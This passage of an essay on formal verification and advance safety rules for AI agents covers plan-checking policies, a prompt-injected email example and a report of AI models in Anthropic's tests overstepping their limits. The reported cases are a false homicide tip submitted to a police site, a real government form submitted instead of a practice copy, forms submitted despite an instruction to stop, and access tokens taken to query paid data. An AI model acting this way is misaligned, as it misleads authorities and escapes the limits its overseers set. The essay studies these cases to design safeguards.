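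Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan from May 2026, reports that the agency moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to open-source tools for writing models, specifications and proofs. The programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, now thinks timely international agreement is less likely.

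The first area of application is cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, the programme is also working with industrial partners to deliver more drugs on time.

ARIA says it made the change because of the pace of AI progress, not because of its critics. Even so, it now starts where critics expect proofs to work best. A firewall handles messages in defined formats, so designing one requires a much smaller model of the world than designing a DNA screener would. Hatfield-Dodds also broadly supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

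Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has co-founded &Truth, a company, to verify software with AI. He told Cade Metz of the New York Times that the formal methods behind recent mathematical breakthroughs can also be applied to software. Metz adds that a program's designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it. Similarly, Bogdan Vasilescu, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says in The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026) that people can't always specify what it means for code to be correct.

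### Checking the plan against a policy

Meijer avoids most of the modelling problem by checking what an agent plans to do with its tools. In the main example, a user asks for a summary of the inbox, and one of the emails tells the agent to send the summary to an outside address. Here is a simplified policy against this:

```
from:    the result of fetch_email
to:      the body of send_email
forbid:  if the recipient is outside valleysharks.com
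```

The agent writes its whole plan as a list of steps, and a code-analysis tool such as CodeQL checks the plan for any path that the policy forbids.

A company can write this policy before it deploys the agent because it already knows its domain name and that its email is private. But the policy only approximates what the company cares about. It would stop the agent from forwarding an invoice to an outside accountant and let it send the summary to a dishonest colleague. It also covers only the email's body, so if the developer later added a subject line to `send_email`, a plan could put the summary there.

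In a 2026 talk, Meijer proposed checking plans against business rules written as Horn clauses, which are if-then rules with a single conclusion. For the shop, one might be:

```
may_refund(customer, order)
    if  owns(customer, order)  and  late(order)
```

A solver can check that every refund in a plan follows from such rules. But it takes `late(order)` from the shop's records, so if the courier wrongly recorded a delivery as late, the solver approves a refund the rule was meant to prevent. Meijer's approach therefore also relies on a world model, but one the shop already maintains.

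### How early people can know a rule

Nearly every program should stay within its own memory, have only the permissions its task requires (the principle of least privilege) and keep secret any data marked as secret. The Perseverance team did not need to know anything about Martian weather to require that its software not crash. Applying least privilege and secrecy takes more information, because someone has to decide which permissions the task requires and which data to mark.

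Other rules are already written down in particular fields. The usual limit on paracetamol for adults is 4 grams in 24 hours. A hospital can build this limit into its dispensing software from the start, but the software also needs a record of recent doses, including any the patient took at home. In double-entry bookkeeping, the debits in each transaction must equal the credits. A program can check this from the transaction alone, although a fraudulent transaction can also balance.

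Written rules can conflict. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a "rulebook" that ranks the rules, so that a car could cross a solid line to avoid hitting a cyclist. Somebody has to choose the ranking, and traffic law may not settle every case.

People learn that they need some safety rules only after an incident. On 6 May 2010, US stock prices plunged and mostly recovered within minutes, and some large companies' shares briefly traded for a cent. The United States already had rules for halting the whole market, but no rule across exchanges for pausing trading in a single stock. The following month, regulators approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 stock whose price moved by 10% within five minutes. Exchanges could have programmed this rule years earlier if they had known they needed it. The pause also delays legitimate trades when news moves a price.

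With a good theory, engineers can work out safety rules before an accident teaches them. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. They hope world models can do the same for AI.

Rules that depend on judgement are the hardest to write in advance. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a household robot that adapts to each person's needs while ensuring that nobody comes to harm. Helping a frail person walk involves some risk of a fall, but if the robot refused all risk, the person might never leave the chair. Engineers can limit the robot's speed and force, but those limits don't determine how much risk it should accept. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary situations may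 stop doing so once an AI optimises for it.

A single machine may need rules of every kind. The owner of a DNA synthesizer can require a login from the first day and can block synthesis of the pathogens on an existing list. Other sequences may be added to the list after an accident. Doctors, patients and regulators still have to decide whether an experimental therapy is worth its risks.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

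On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated process in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

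Anthropic had given the model some rules in advance, which The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes from the company's October report. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Software can recognise a login or a purchase fairly reliably, but deciding what is destructive takes judgement.

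Here are some rules that Anthropic could have written beforehand:

| Rule | Would it have stopped the tip? | Legitimate work it would also stop |
|---|---|---|
| The agent may read pages but not submit forms | Yes | Bookings, applications, some searches and honest tips |
| The agent may not submit forms to `.gov` addresses | No | Many licence renewals and benefit claims |
| Any text in a form must come from the user | Yes, because there was no user | Letters and applications that the agent drafts |
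| A person must approve each form | Yes, if the reviewer noticed the problem | Unattended work |
| The agent may not make false statements | Only if something could detect them | Little, if the detector made no mistakes |

The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police site is PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, so a ban on `.gov` addresses would not have blocked the tip. A ban on false statements would have described the problem best, but no checker could have enforced it from the text alone, because the same sentence would have been a proper tip if a real witness had dictated it to the agent.

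The rule about where the text comes from does distinguish these cases. The developer could give the form-submission function this type:

```
submit : (Form, FromUser[Text]) ->{web} Receipt
```

Only the part of the harness that receives the user's messages could create a `FromUser` value, much as only a database lookup could create a `Trusted Bib` in ELBA. The agent could then pass on a witness's words but not make up a statement of its own. To let the agent draft a complaint, the developer would need to add a function that shows the draft to the user and returns it as `FromUser` once the user approves it.

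The read-only rule is the simplest, and it follows from least privilege. It would have stopped the process from completing any task that ended with submitting a form, but Anthropic could have provided practice copies of websites for those tasks. Anthropic would also have had to cut the agent off from the real sites. In another case that Search Engine Journal describes, a research model was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form but submitted the real one after the practice version didn't load or the model mistakenly closed it.

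The read-only rule would limit a customer's browsing agent much more, since people often want such an agent to fill in forms. A compromise is to let the agent fill in a form and stop before the last step. Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 this instruction in a separate test, but the model submitted forms several times because it predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A checker could make the same mistake, since a web page doesn't have to indicate which button is final. The checker could block everything the agent tries to send, but many longer forms send each page as the user completes it, so the agent would often get no further than the first page.

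Even the read-only rule would not have covered everything in Anthropic's report. Claude Mythos 5 took access tokens from a settings file on a local government's property map and used them to query data that normally costs money. Because the model only read data, preventing this would require a separate rule about which credentials an agent may use. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in the report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction when it can't finish a task. The false tip doesn't fit that description, because no restriction was blocking the model.

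The principle behind the read-only rule was decades old, but Anthropic's instructions to the model did not apply it to forms. The company discovered the false homicide tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), the company ended the process and added a validation step for future tests.

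Anthropic has since extended its suspension of live internet access from cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations to all its internal evaluations, until it is confident that its safeguards reliably catch such behaviour. The new safeguards blocked every reported case when the company tested them, but it already knew about those cases. The broader suspension has also forced Anthropic to drop some public evaluations and move others offline, because public tests of web search normally use the live internet.
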